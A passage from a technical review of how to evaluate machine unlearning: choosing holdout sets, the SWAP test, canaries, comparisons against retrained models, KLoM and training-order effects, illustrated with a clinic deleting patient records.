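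The clinic should compare the 100 patients who later withdraw with the left-out patients who also ask it to delete their records, not with all 2,500 who were left out, because people who withdraw are not typical patients. If 1% of the patients it trained on and 1% of those it left out withdraw, it will have 100 patients in the first group and about 25 in the second. Both groups chose to leave, presumably for the same reasons, so the comparison is fair even if the clinic never learns those reasons. With so few patients in the second group, however, the test would detect only a large effect.

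This design fails if training on people's records affects whether they ask for deletion. For example, some users may ask because a chatbot has repeated their details. Users whose data the developer left out of training will rarely have that reason, so the two groups of requests no longer match.

The developer could instead hold back a random tenth of the passages by each author who has many texts. If a novelist later asks for deletion, the held-back tenth of her work serves as the holdout set, so the developer does not need to find comparable text by somebody else. But this test is narrower, because training on the other nine-tenths also teaches the model her characters and habits of style, which help it predict the held-back passages. If an unlearning method removed the exact wording but left all this general knowledge, the two sets would look alike and the AUC would be near 0.5, even though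 a retrained model would know much less about her.

Random assignment also costs the developer some training data, and it has to happen before anyone knows who will ask to leave.

### Exchanging the forget and test sets

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, propose running the whole experiment twice, with the forget set and the holdout set (which they call the test set) changing places. They call this the *SWAP test*. For the clinic, it would work as follows:

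1. Keep the 9,900 retained records fixed, and take two sets of 100 further records, F and T.
2. Train a model on the retained records and F, then apply the unlearning method to F. Run an attack that labels each record "forgotten" or "never used". Subtract the share of T that it labels "forgotten" from the share of F that it labels "forgotten".
3. Start again, training on the retained records and T and then unlearning T. Run the same attack, and this time subtract the share for F from the share for T.
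4. Average the two differences and ignore the sign. This is the attack's advantage.

Tu and colleagues define *unlearning quality* as 1 minus the advantage of the best possible attack. In practice, they use the best of several known attacks.

Retraining gets an advantage of zero by this measure, whatever the attack. Retraining without F and retraining without T both use the same 9,900 records, so the two halves of the experiment produce models from the same distribution. If the attack flags a share p of F and a share q of T in the first half, it should flag the same shares in the second. The differences are p − q and q − p, which add up to zero.

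Suppose an attack labels everyone under 40 "forgotten" without looking at the model. If 80% of F and 20% of T are under 40, its difference is +0.6 in the first half and −0.6 in the second. These cancel to give an advantage of zero, even if the evaluator does not know that age was the problem. The attack must use the same rule in both halves. If it knows which set the developer has just unlearned, it could reverse its rule for the second half and gain an advantage from age alone.

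The same exchange works for AUCs. In the false pass at the start of this section, the shift and the memory were both 0.5. With F as the forget set, the AUC is 0.50. After the exchange, the shift has the opposite sign, so d is −1 and the AUC falls to 0.24. The average is 0.37, which is below 0.5 and so a sign of the memory. For the retrained model, the AUCs are 0.64 and 0.36, which average exactly 0.5.

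The forget set F and test set T must be exchanged exactly, because two ordinary random splits can leave some records in the same set. Suppose F is {A, B} and T is {C, D} in one split, and F is {A, C} and T is {B, D} in another. A is in the forget set both times, and D is in the test set both times. Tu and colleagues describe an attack that stores this fact, draws records from the unknown set until it gets A or D, and then answers correctly every time. It never uses the model, yet it has an advantage of 1 even against retraining. If it could draw only one record and guessed at random on B and C, its advantage would still be 0.5. After an exact exchange, no record stays in the same set, so there is nothing to store. Real attacks rarely contain such a table, but Tu and colleagues warn that an attack with learned rules could come to approximate one if an evaluator used only a few splits.

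Tu and colleagues use six records to show how a seemingly simpler test, running one split and subtracting the retrained model's result, can go wrong. On a retrained model, an attack gives records A to F scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and it labels a record "forgotten" if the score is at least 0.5. Unlike in MUSE, a higher score here means a stronger suspicion. Whichever records Method 1 is supposed to remove, it leaves enough memory of them to raise their scores by 0.1. Method 2 is worse and raises them by 0.2.

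| Model | Accuracy, forgetting A, B, C | Accuracy, forgetting D, E, F | Advantage in the SWAP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2/6 | 4/6 | 0 |
| Method 1 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Method 2 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |

If an evaluator uses D, E and F as the forget set and subtracts the retrained model's accuracy from each method's, both methods score zero, and the evaluator would conclude that they were as good as retraining. E and F were already above the cutoff and D stays below it, so the extra memory changes no labels. Using A, B and C as the forget set reveals the difference, and the SWAP test detects it because it runs the comparison in both directions.

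The yes-or-no cutoff causes part of the problem. If the evaluator forgot D, E and F but calculated AUCs instead of accuracies, the AUC would rise from 5/9 for retraining to 5.5/9 and 6.5/9 for the two methods. Subtracting AUCs is therefore safer than subtracting accuracies, but the earlier table shows that it still understates memory when the shift is large.

### What the SWAP test found, and what it leaves out

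Tu and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10 with seven unlearning methods, including retraining, and averaged the scores of three models for each split. Retraining had an unlearning quality of 0.993, almost exactly as the theory predicts. A model with no unlearning scored 0.587. Two methods that changed only the last layer of the network scored 0.576 and 0.574, so the test detected no unlearning from either. The best approximate method, SSD (selective synaptic dampening), weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set and scored 0.888.

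The SSD result is uncertain. When Tu and colleagues calculated a plain AUC between the forget and test sets, SSD had the worst result, 0.76, compared with 0.62 for no unlearning. They present this as a fault of the plain AUC, but they had divided the images at random, so there should have been little shift to inflate it. SSD may instead have left a clear difference between the sets, which the yes-or-no attacks in the SWAP test missed because their cutoffs were in the wrong place. The exchange wouldn't have fixed this, because it removes an attack's bias without making a weak attack stronger.

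The paper also proves that a method that satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning can't have a large advantage. When δ is 0, the limit is

advantage ≤ 2 × (1 − 2/(e^ε + 1)).

This limit is useful only when ε is below about 1.1, because above that it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage. The main image experiments used ε values of 50 or more, so the theorem doesn't constrain their results. A smaller experiment, which trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, is a better check because its ε values ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. The limits were about 0.30 to 0.76, and the measured advantages were only 0.003 to 0.010.

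The SWAP test would cancel the shift between withdrawn and new patients, because this needs only a fixed retain set and two sets of equal size. But the result would still average over removing each group, and one group might be much harder for an unlearning method to remove than the other. If the method left some memory of the withdrawn patients and overcorrected when removing the new ones, the two errors could cancel. Tu and colleagues' wider theory assumes that the forget set is a uniform random sample. They note that other kinds of request, such as removing a whole class of images, are harder to carry out and analyse.

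A developer could apply the test to Books by cutting the forget and holdout sets to the same length, fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the holdout passages, and then unlearning those passages. This is practical because MUSE adds the novels only in the last stage of training. If the forget set was part of the main training run, the exchange requires a second main run, which takes about as much compute as the retraining the developer wanted to avoid.

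Tu and colleagues suggest running the test on a smaller dataset, since their ranking of methods stayed mostly the same at different sizes. But the scores changed with dataset size. NegGrad, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, scored 0.124 on the smallest dataset and 0.656 on the largest, and rose from last to fourth out of six. A small experiment can help a developer choose a method, but it can't show how the method would score on the full model.

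### Planting canaries

A *canary* is an invented record made only to test the model. The clinic could write 200 fictitious patient records and toss a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data, so about 100 would go in. When the real patients withdraw, the clinic would add those canaries to the forget set, run the unlearning method, and compare the forgotten canaries with the ones it never used. The coin toss removes any systematic shift between the two groups, and the clinic knows for certain which canaries were in the training data.

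Auditing differential privacy can also take a lot of compute. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues note in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* that some existing audits need too many training runs to be practical, while newer ones need only one. Canaries suit a single run because a separate coin toss decides whether each one is included, so one model can provide hundreds of independent trials.

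A test with canaries measures how well the method removes canaries, and the real records that people ask to have removed may behave differently. A string of random characters is unusual, and a model may memorise it more readily than an ordinary sentence. A fictitious patient with ordinary details may affect the model less than a real patient with a rare disease. The clinic should write several kinds of canaries, including some that resemble its most unusual patients, and report results for each kind separately.

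Canaries also have drawbacks. False medical records could make a model slightly worse at predicting real patients' outcomes, so the clinic can't add many. And if the people who run the unlearning method know which records are canaries, they can take special care to remove those, so an outside evaluator would have to keep the list secret until the unlearning was finished.

### Model suites with randomly inserted text

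Few researchers can afford to train a large language model just to plant canaries in it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of such models, with one or eight billion parameters, and released them for others to use. The *standard* model in each pair was trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of ordinary English web text. The *perturbed* model was trained on the same text in almost the same order, but with extra material inserted, including biographies, chat logs, passages from books and questions from standard tests.

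Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents from the web text that matched the material they planned to insert. They then randomly assigned each planned text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller collections used fewer of these levels. They placed the copies between ordinary documents, so the model trained on them in the same way as on any other text. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

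The texts assigned to appear zero times serve as the holdout set. They came from the same sources as the inserted texts, and only random assignment separated the two groups. Attacks distinguished members from non-members more easily when the members had appeared more often. An evaluator of unlearning can therefore control how strongly the model memorized the forget set by choosing texts that appeared between one and 256 times. With real data, a low score could mean that the method worked or that the model had barely learned the text before unlearning. Knowing the number of copies helps to tell these apart.

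The standard model is a useful second reference, but it isn't equivalent to a retrained model. If an evaluator unlearns only some of the biographies, a retrained model would have trained on all the other insertions, whereas the standard model trained on none. This difference may not matter much, because Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one broad category of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test questions), and found that each behaved like the fully perturbed model on its own category.

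Within a category, however, texts can affect one another. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank reasoning questions, training on some questions (the members) made the model *worse* at others it had never seen (the non-members). A random split still gives a fair test of whether a particular question was in the training data, but the difference between the two groups doesn't capture the whole effect of training on the members. The novelist's held-back passages would raise the same difficulty, though training would probably make them easier to predict.

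The suite can show which unlearning methods work on models of this size and text of these kinds. Its largest training set was 500 billion tokens, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. Wei and colleagues found that, for the same number of copies, memorization was weaker with a larger training set and stronger with a larger model, so a developer can't assume a result holds for a commercial model that is bigger in both respects.

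### Generating new holdout data

If a program generated the forget set, an evaluator may be able to run it again, as Dorna and colleagues did for TOFU's invented authors. The new authors are as good as authors set aside before training, provided that the process hasn't changed and the evaluator repeats any later selection. If the designers had discarded dull or repetitive authors, for example, a new unfiltered batch would differ from the ones they kept. Regeneration is no longer possible once a company withdraws the version of the model that wrote the originals.

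This doesn't help with text that people wrote. An evaluator can ask a language model to imitate such text, for example by giving it the first half of each of the novelist's passages and asking for a new second half. But language models tend to write text that other language models find easy to predict. If the imitations have lower scores than the novelist's own unseen prose would have had, the shift is positive and hides memory, as in the clinic's false pass. Imitations that are half a standard deviation too predictable would hide a memory of 0.5.

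The evaluator can estimate this error if they have some of the novelist's real unpublished prose. Running the attack on that prose and on imitations of it, using a model trained on neither, would show how much easier the imitations are. But an evaluator with enough of her unpublished prose for a good estimate could probably use it as the holdout set. The imitating model may also have been trained on her novels and copy from them, which would put members in the holdout set and make memorization harder to detect.

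### When the data is already in a deployed model

Most deletion requests concern models already in use. By then it is too late to leave records out at random or plant canaries in the original training run. If the developer kept a random test split, it will match only a forget set that is also a random sample.

A developer could insert canaries by training the finished model a little further, but the model would then have seen them last, which affects how well it memorises them. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than when the insertions were spread throughout training. Late canaries would therefore test whether the method can remove recently memorised text, while the real forget set might have been learned earlier and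 retained more weakly. A method could easily do better on one kind of text than on the other.

The SWAP test can use a deployed model as one half of the experiment. For the other half, the developer would have to train a second model by the same procedure, with a holdout set in place of the forget set. If a full training run is feasible, the developer would usually learn more by training on the retain set alone, because the resulting model shows directly how a model behaves on the deleted records when it was never trained on them.

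## Obtaining a retrained model and knowing how far to trust it

The clinic could train a new model on its 9,900 retained records with fairly little compute, but the developer of a large language model usually can't do the same. Even where retraining is practical, a single retrained model is an uncertain reference, because another run of the same procedure would give a somewhat different model.

### Why the second model is rarely available

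The main obstacle to obtaining a retrained model is the compute required. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters on small, specialised datasets, which took about 12 hours on four H100 chips. This training covered about 81,000 examples, counting repeats. Even at 500 tokens each, that is only about 40 million tokens, while Llama 3's original training used 15 trillion, roughly 370,000 times as many.

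Retraining also requires the retain set and the recipe, which includes the code, the settings and the order of the data. A company that builds on Llama or Qwen downloads finished weights without the full training data, so it couldn't retrain the model even with unlimited computing power. The original developer may have the same problem if it has since lost some of the data or changed its code.

Repeated requests require more retraining because each one defines a new retain set. If the clinic's 100 patients withdrew on 100 different days and it tested every deletion, it would need 100 retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning is pointless if testing it takes more computation than retraining. A developer could test a method once and then reuse it, but only if its performance carries over to new data. When Triantafillou and colleagues moved methods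 tuned on photographs of faces to a similar-sized set of handwritten characters, some of the best methods still did well after light tuning, but they found no settings that worked for one leading method.

### Benchmarks that delete only fine-tuning data

MUSE and TOFU avoid most of the computation of retraining by adding the forget set during fine-tuning, to a base model that had not seen it. Retraining then repeats only the fine-tuning. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) did the same in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, with models that answer questions about pictures. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, including 100 in the forget set, and changed only about 0.1% of its parameters. One consumer graphics card was enough. They chose to delete fine-tuning data because no retrained model exists for knowledge learned during the original training.

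These benchmarks leave the deletion of pretraining data largely untested. A document from pretraining may have quotations and paraphrases scattered through the retain set, and the model may have trained on trillions of tokens after it. Khan and colleagues caution that knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. But Yu and colleagues found that unlearning was usually slowest when the forget set was the last data the model had trained on, which would make fine-tuning data harder to remove. A benchmark result therefore doesn't show whether the same method would do better or worse on pretraining data.

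Errors in preparing the data can also spoil a benchmark's retrained model. MMBench, one of the question sets that Khan and colleagues used, repeats its questions with the answer options in different orders, so its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions. If an evaluator splits the rows at random, about half of the forget questions have a copy in the retain set, so the retrained model is still trained on those questions.

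The original model must also have learned the forget set. Khan and colleagues required it to answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget questions correctly than the retrained model did. One benchmark failed this check, with 18.9% against 6.2%, a gap so small that sampling error on 100 questions could hide any difference between methods. Coding mistakes can also keep the model from learning the forget set, without any warning. In a correct training run, accuracy on the forget questions rose 31 points more than accuracy on unseen questions. When the researchers deliberately cut training to a single pass through the data, this difference fell to two points, but the program still finished normally.

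### One procedure, many retrained models

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues explain in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that training runs differ because a random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training batches. Two retrained models might be equally accurate overall but assign different probabilities to a particular patient's true outcome, such as 0.55 and 0.80.

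Little has been published on how much retrained language models vary, beyond hints such as the non-zero PrivLeak scores of Di Gennaro and colleagues' retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack on 500 retrained image models and 500 unlearned ones for each method, but the confidence intervals were too wide for strong conclusions about how the methods compared.

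Khan and colleagues used only one retrained model in each setting, and acknowledge this as a limitation. In one setting, their attack had an advantage of 0.19 on the retrained model but only 0.01 on the original, even though the retrained model had never seen the forget questions. With one retrained model, nobody can tell whether this was a quirk of that training run.

### How the NeurIPS competition compared sets of models

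In the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that estimated a person's age group from their face. The organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, ran each submitted method 512 times on one original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

For each forget image, every model supplied one number, a rescaled version of the probability it gave to the correct age group. The organisers then tried many threshold rules for separating the 512 unlearned models from the 512 retrained ones. From each rule's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), they estimated ε as the larger of

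ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR),

and kept the largest estimate from any rule. Suppose that δ is negligible and that the best rule mistakes 10% of the retrained models for unlearned ones and misses 60% of the unlearned ones. The estimate is then ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39.

An image with an ε below 0.5 scores one point, and every further 0.5 halves the points, so an image with an ε of 1.39 gets a quarter of a point. (This follows the paper's description, which numbers the bands of ε from 1. Its printed formula would number them from 0, which would double every score.) The method's forgetting score is the average over the forget set. The organisers then multiplied this score by two ratios, the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the retrained model's on the retain set and the same ratio on the test set. A method with a forgetting score of 0.10 and ratios of 95% and 90% would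 have a final score of about 0.086.

The number of models limits how large an ε the test can measure. With N models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/N, so the estimate can't exceed ln N unless a rule separates the two groups perfectly. That limit is about 6.2 for N = 512 and 2.3 for N = 10.

After the competition, the organisers repeated the comparison with 1,024 models of each kind and 20 fresh sets of models, which required more than 20,000 retrained models. Most of the versions that needed less computation ranked the methods in the same order. The exception was the version used in the competition, which started every run from the same original model and underrated one method that added no random noise of its own. An evaluator should therefore apply a method to several original models.

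The comparison also showed that average accuracy can miss differences in how well methods forget. Several methods had similar gaps between their accuracy on the forget set and the retrained models' accuracy, but very different forgetting scores.

### KLoM

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, proposed a simpler comparison called *KLoM*, the KL divergence of margins. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. For each image, they calculate the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, then sort each group into 20 bins. If p is the share of retrained models in a bin and q is the share of unlearned ones,

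KLoM = Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over the bins.

KLoM is 0 when the two histograms are identical. The researchers replace the zero in an empty bin with 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12. Suppose for simplicity that there are three bins, which hold 20%, 60% and 20% of the retrained models. If they hold 10%, 50% and 40% of the unlearned models, KLoM is about 0.11. If the middle bin holds all the unlearned models, KLoM is about 3.7, even though the average margin may be the same as for retraining.

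Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM for images in the forget, retain and validation sets. They report the 95th percentile as well as the average, so a few badly handled images still affect the result. A method that ruins the model might pass a test that compares forgotten images with unseen ones, but it scores badly on KLoM because the ruined model's margins are very different from those of retrained models.

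With 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, even perfect unlearning would rarely give a KLoM score of exactly 0. If one retrained model falls in a bin that contains no unlearned models, that bin alone adds about 0.07. The evaluator should therefore also calculate KLoM between two separate groups of retrained models and treat the result as the best score a method could be expected to reach.

The choice of reference models can also change the score, so a report should state which were used. Georgiev and colleagues allow any useful models that do not depend on the forget set, including models trained by a different procedure or combinations of several models.

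They also found a way to predict what retrained models would output. They trained 20,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the data and used the results to estimate how much each training image contributed to each output. Subtracting the forget set's contributions from the original model's output closely approximated the retrained models' output. Predictions based on only 1,000 classifiers were good enough for effective unlearning. Training the classifiers takes a lot of compute, but a developer only has to do it once and can reuse the estimates for later unlearning requests. They tested this only on small image models.

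### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train language models in stages, such as pretraining on general text, instruction tuning and safety training. Yu and colleagues asked whether an unlearning method can match retraining if it doesn't know the order of those stages. They studied *local* methods, which change the model using only gradients calculated on the forget set. A gradient measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local, but GradDiff is not, because it also trains on the retain set.

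The problem arises in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model's prediction for every record is that weight. Dataset A has one record, with the value 1, and dataset B has one record, with the value 0. Each training stage moves the weight halfway to the dataset's value, as the paper's training rule does with a suitable setting. If the weight starts at 0, training on A moves it to 0.5, and then training on B moves it to 0.25. In the opposite order, training on B leaves it at 0, and then training on A moves it to 0.5.

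Now suppose A is the forget set. A model retrained on B alone has a weight of 0, whichever order the developer used originally. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 increases the distance between the weight and A's value by 10% at each step.

| Original order | Weight before unlearning | After 3 steps | After 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

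The right number of steps is three for one model and about seven for the other. A developer who knows neither the order nor the retrained weight can't tell when to stop. The gap between the two models also grows from 0.25 to 0.49 after seven steps.

Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression with many weights and two training stages. After t steps of gradient ascent, once t is large enough, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

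C × (1 + ρ)^(2t).

C depends on how much the models initially differed in the directions that the forget set affects. The growth rate ρ, which is 0.1 in the example, depends on the forget set and the step size. When the squared difference between the models exceeds 4 times the allowed error, at least one of them must be further from the retrained model than allowed.

The theorem assumes one retrained target for both models. This is correct if the forget set is a whole stage, because removing it leaves the same remaining stages. If the forget set is only part of a stage, each order has its own retrained model, and the theorem doesn't show whether a few steps could bring each original model close to its own target. Exponential growth after many steps is also unsurprising, because gradient ascent ruins almost any model if it runs long enough. In practice, it is more important to know whether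 the order matters in the first few steps, when a developer might still stop.

To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They trained on the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order, so all four versions of a model had the same retrained target. They then unlearned the refusals with each of the three local methods, producing 60 unlearned models. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The score is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher number means more forgetting.

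| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The two largest models used a smaller step size, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, the model forgot least when the refusals had come last. According to the published scores, the same was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Unlearning's effect on other skills also depended on the order of the stages. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on the mathematics questions varied by more than 20%.

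The model's outputs before unlearning did not fully explain these differences. For two of the Llama models, versions that gave nearly identical predictions at the start diverged once unlearning began.

The order of training also affected how widely the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became unlikely, but only in the two orders where the model had learned the unlearned wording before it and before the refusal. In the other four, a test that used only the unlearned wording would have overstated the forgetting.

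These experiments compare training orders with one another and never with a retrained model, so they don't show how far any unlearned model was from its target. Yu and colleagues repeated them with several seeds only for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the results from different seeds were close at first but moved apart as unlearning continued. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be ordinary variation between runs, though the difference between a fall of 14.9 and one of 2.9 probably isn't.

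The theorem does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as sharding), or certified methods that rely on stronger access or assumptions. A method that knows the order of the stages could also adjust to it. Falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that a method will match retraining. For example, GradDiff uses the retain set but still overshot badly on the News half of MUSE.

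### A retrained model can still know the answers

A retrained model often predicts deleted records correctly because it has learned from similar ones. Zhao and colleagues use the *memorization score*, the probability that a model predicts a record correctly when trained on it minus the probability when trained without it. Suppose 98% of models predict a typical patient's record correctly when trained on it, and 95% do when trained without it. The score is 0.03, so there is almost nothing to unlearn. For an unusual patient, the figures might be 96% and 20%, giving a score of 0.76, and an unlearning method would have to change the model's prediction substantially.

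In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the retrained models answered 77–85% of the forget questions correctly, compared with 95–100% for the original models. An unlearning method that reduces accuracy below the retrained model's level is therefore moving away from its target.

Khan and colleagues measured a model's distance from this target by adding the gap in accuracy on the forget set to the gap on the retain set. On MMBench, one original model correctly answered 99% of the forget questions and 95% of the retain questions, while the retrained model correctly answered 81% and 96%, so the original's distance was 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. An unlearned model that correctly answered 50% and 80% would have a distance of 0.47. Judged only by how low its forget accuracy was, it would look better than the original model, which had unlearned nothing, but it would be further from the retrained model.

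This happened in practice when the updates were too strong. Khan and colleagues tried six methods at three learning rates, across 234 unlearned models. For one of the original models, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate. At the highest rate, the result on MMBench was also the furthest from retraining, with a distance of 1.49, because the model had lost most of its accuracy on the retain set too.

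An unlearned model can match the retrained model's accuracy and still differ from it internally. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, 132 were closer to the retrained model's accuracies than the original model was. But 159 were further than the original from the retrained model in their internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Activations can differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted data, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the knowledge remained.

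Reordering the answer options gives more direct evidence of remaining knowledge. Khan and colleagues trained one model on several orders of the options, so that it learned the content of the answers as well as their positions. After unlearning, they reordered the options in the science questions that the model now got wrong. The unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

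### Using the spread of retrained models as a yardstick

An evaluator who can retrain the model several times can measure how much the retrained models differ from one another and judge the unlearned model against those differences.

1. Remove copies of forget records from the retain set, and check that the original model fits the forget set clearly better than a retrained one does.
2. Start from a model that has never seen the forget set. This can be the base model for fine-tuning, or a copy saved during training just before the first forget record. A late saved copy reduces the cost, but the resulting spread leaves out any variation from earlier in training.
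3. Keep the retain set, architecture, data processing, order of stages, number of passes and training settings the same as for the original model. Keep the test questions and scoring rules the same for every model.
4. Change only the random seed, which sets any new initial weights and the order of records within each stage.
5. Run the test on the original model, the unlearned model and every retrained model.
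6. Report each retrained model's score, with the mean, standard deviation and range.
7. Treat each retrained model in turn as if it were the unlearned one, and compare it with the others. If many of them fail, the pass mark is too strict.

The number of retrained models depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Retrained models | What they allow |
|---|---|
| 1 | A rough gap, with no estimate of chance variation |
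| 5 | An estimate of the standard deviation, itself uncertain by about 35% |
| 39 | A check of whether one unlearned model falls outside the normal range, with a 5% false alarm rate |
| 100 | KLoM for individual records |
| 512 | The competition's ε for individual records, up to about 6.2 |

The figure of 39 comes from ranking the unlearned model's score among the scores of n retrained models. If the unlearned model behaved just like another retrained model, its score would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it would be the lowest or the highest is therefore 2/(n + 1), which is 5% for 39 retrained models and 50% for three.

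In the example with patients A, B and C, the average loss on the forget set was 0.43 for the original model, 0.77 for the unlearned model and 0.90 for one retrained model. Suppose the clinic got the same averages for all 100 withdrawn patients, then retrained the model 39 times and got a mean loss of 0.90. If the retrained models' losses ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, the unlearned model would be well outside that range, and the clinic could report that about 28% of the gap between the original and retrained models remained. If they ranged from 0.69 to 1.11, the unlearned model's loss would be within the range, and this test would find no difference. The unlearned model's outputs for individual patients could still differ from those of the retrained models, so the clinic would need KLoM or a similar test to check each patient.

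At the speed Yu and colleagues reported, repeating their fine-tuning of the eight-billion-parameter model 39 times would take about 20 days on four H100 chips. A developer who can do only five runs should publish all five scores but not use their range as a pass mark, because a sixth retrained model would fall outside that range a third of the time.

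## Testing when no retrained model exists

An evaluator who cannot obtain a retrained model has to use a substitute, and every substitute relies on an assumption in place of that model. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", recommends that evaluators use the strongest reasonable substitute and state which one they used.

| Substitute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Unseen records, tested on the unlearned model | The forget records would look like these if the model had never trained on them |
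| The original model | A change concentrated on the forget records means that their influence is gone |
| A copy of the model from before it learned the forget set | Unseen facts of the same kind show how the forget facts would have behaved |
| A smaller model that can be retrained | The unlearning method works equally well on the large model |
| A mathematical guarantee | The theorem's conditions hold, and the developer ran the procedure it describes |

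### Dependence between records trained together

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, start from the idea that records leave a shared mark on a model when it trains on them together. The model's internal responses to those records should then be statistically dependent, while its responses to unseen records should not. The test examines groups of records:

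1. Draw a group from the forget set and collect the model's activations for each record, usually from the layer just before the output.
2. Split the group into two halves of n records. Within each half, measure the similarity of every pair of records as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where x and x′ are their activations and σ is the square root of the number of activations per record. Identical responses score 1 and very different ones score nearly 0.
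3. Put the similarities into two matrices, K and L, and calculate the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC = Tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)². The matrix H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal.
4. Shuffle the order of the second half 200 times, recalculating HSIC each time.
5. Do the same for a group of retained records and a group of unseen ones.
6. Class the forget group as unseen if its 200 values are distributed more like the unseen group's than the retained group's.
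7. Repeat this for 100 groups from the forget set and report the share classed as unseen.

The fourth step undermines the explanation. Shuffling breaks any link between particular records in the two halves, so the 200 values cannot reflect such a link. Averaged over all possible shuffles, HSIC is approximately (1 − a)(1 − b)/n, where a and b are the average similarities within each half and n is the number of records per half. With 500 records per half, it is 0.00032 if both averages are 0.6 and 0.0005 if both are 0.5. The test therefore measures how spread out the model's responses are, not how they depend on one another. The paper's proof has a related gap. It cancels most terms because the records in the two halves are drawn independently, but the same argument would cancel the terms it keeps.

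The test may still detect training, since training tends to push different classes further apart. But the spread also depends on which classes a group contains and how difficult its records are, so the test still needs an unseen holdout set that matches the forget group.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the test could distinguish retained images from deleted ones on retrained models. They report F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, ResNet-18, a standard network, gave an F1 of 0.88 for groups of 400 images and 0.95 for groups of 1,000. On a shallower network, the scores were 0.61 and 0.66, below the 0.67 that a rule calling every group "trained on" would have scored.

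They then tested four approximate methods on ResNet-18, with groups of 1,000 images.

| Method | Accuracy on forget images | Attack success rate | Forget groups classed as unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

The membership inference attack gave nearly the same result for retraining, random labels, SalUn and Unroll, while the new test gave widely different results. The new test's result for Unroll is plausible, because that model still classified almost every forget image correctly. But the random-label model was nearly as accurate on those images, over five points above the retrained model, and it still passed the new test for most groups. Training on random labels may change the spread of a model's responses without removing what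 it learned.

The clinic could not rely on this test for its 100 withdrawn patients, because the smallest groups in these experiments had 400 records.

### Estimating how much of the forget set looks unseen

*SMI*, short for statistical membership inference, treats the forget set's features as a mixture of two known distributions:

F(forget) ≈ (1 − ρ) × F(retained) + ρ × F(unseen).

The features are numbers that the unlearned model computes for each record, such as its outputs. A ρ of 0 means that the forget set still looks like training data, and a ρ of 1 means that it looks entirely unseen. The basic version chooses the ρ that best reproduces the forget features' covariance, meaning how they vary together. A second version, SMI-M, first applies a kernel, a similarity function like the one above, which lets it compare whole distributions through their averages. If μ denotes such an average,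 the solution is

ρ = ⟨μ(retained) − μ(forget), μ(retained) − μ(unseen)⟩ / ‖μ(retained) − μ(unseen)‖²,

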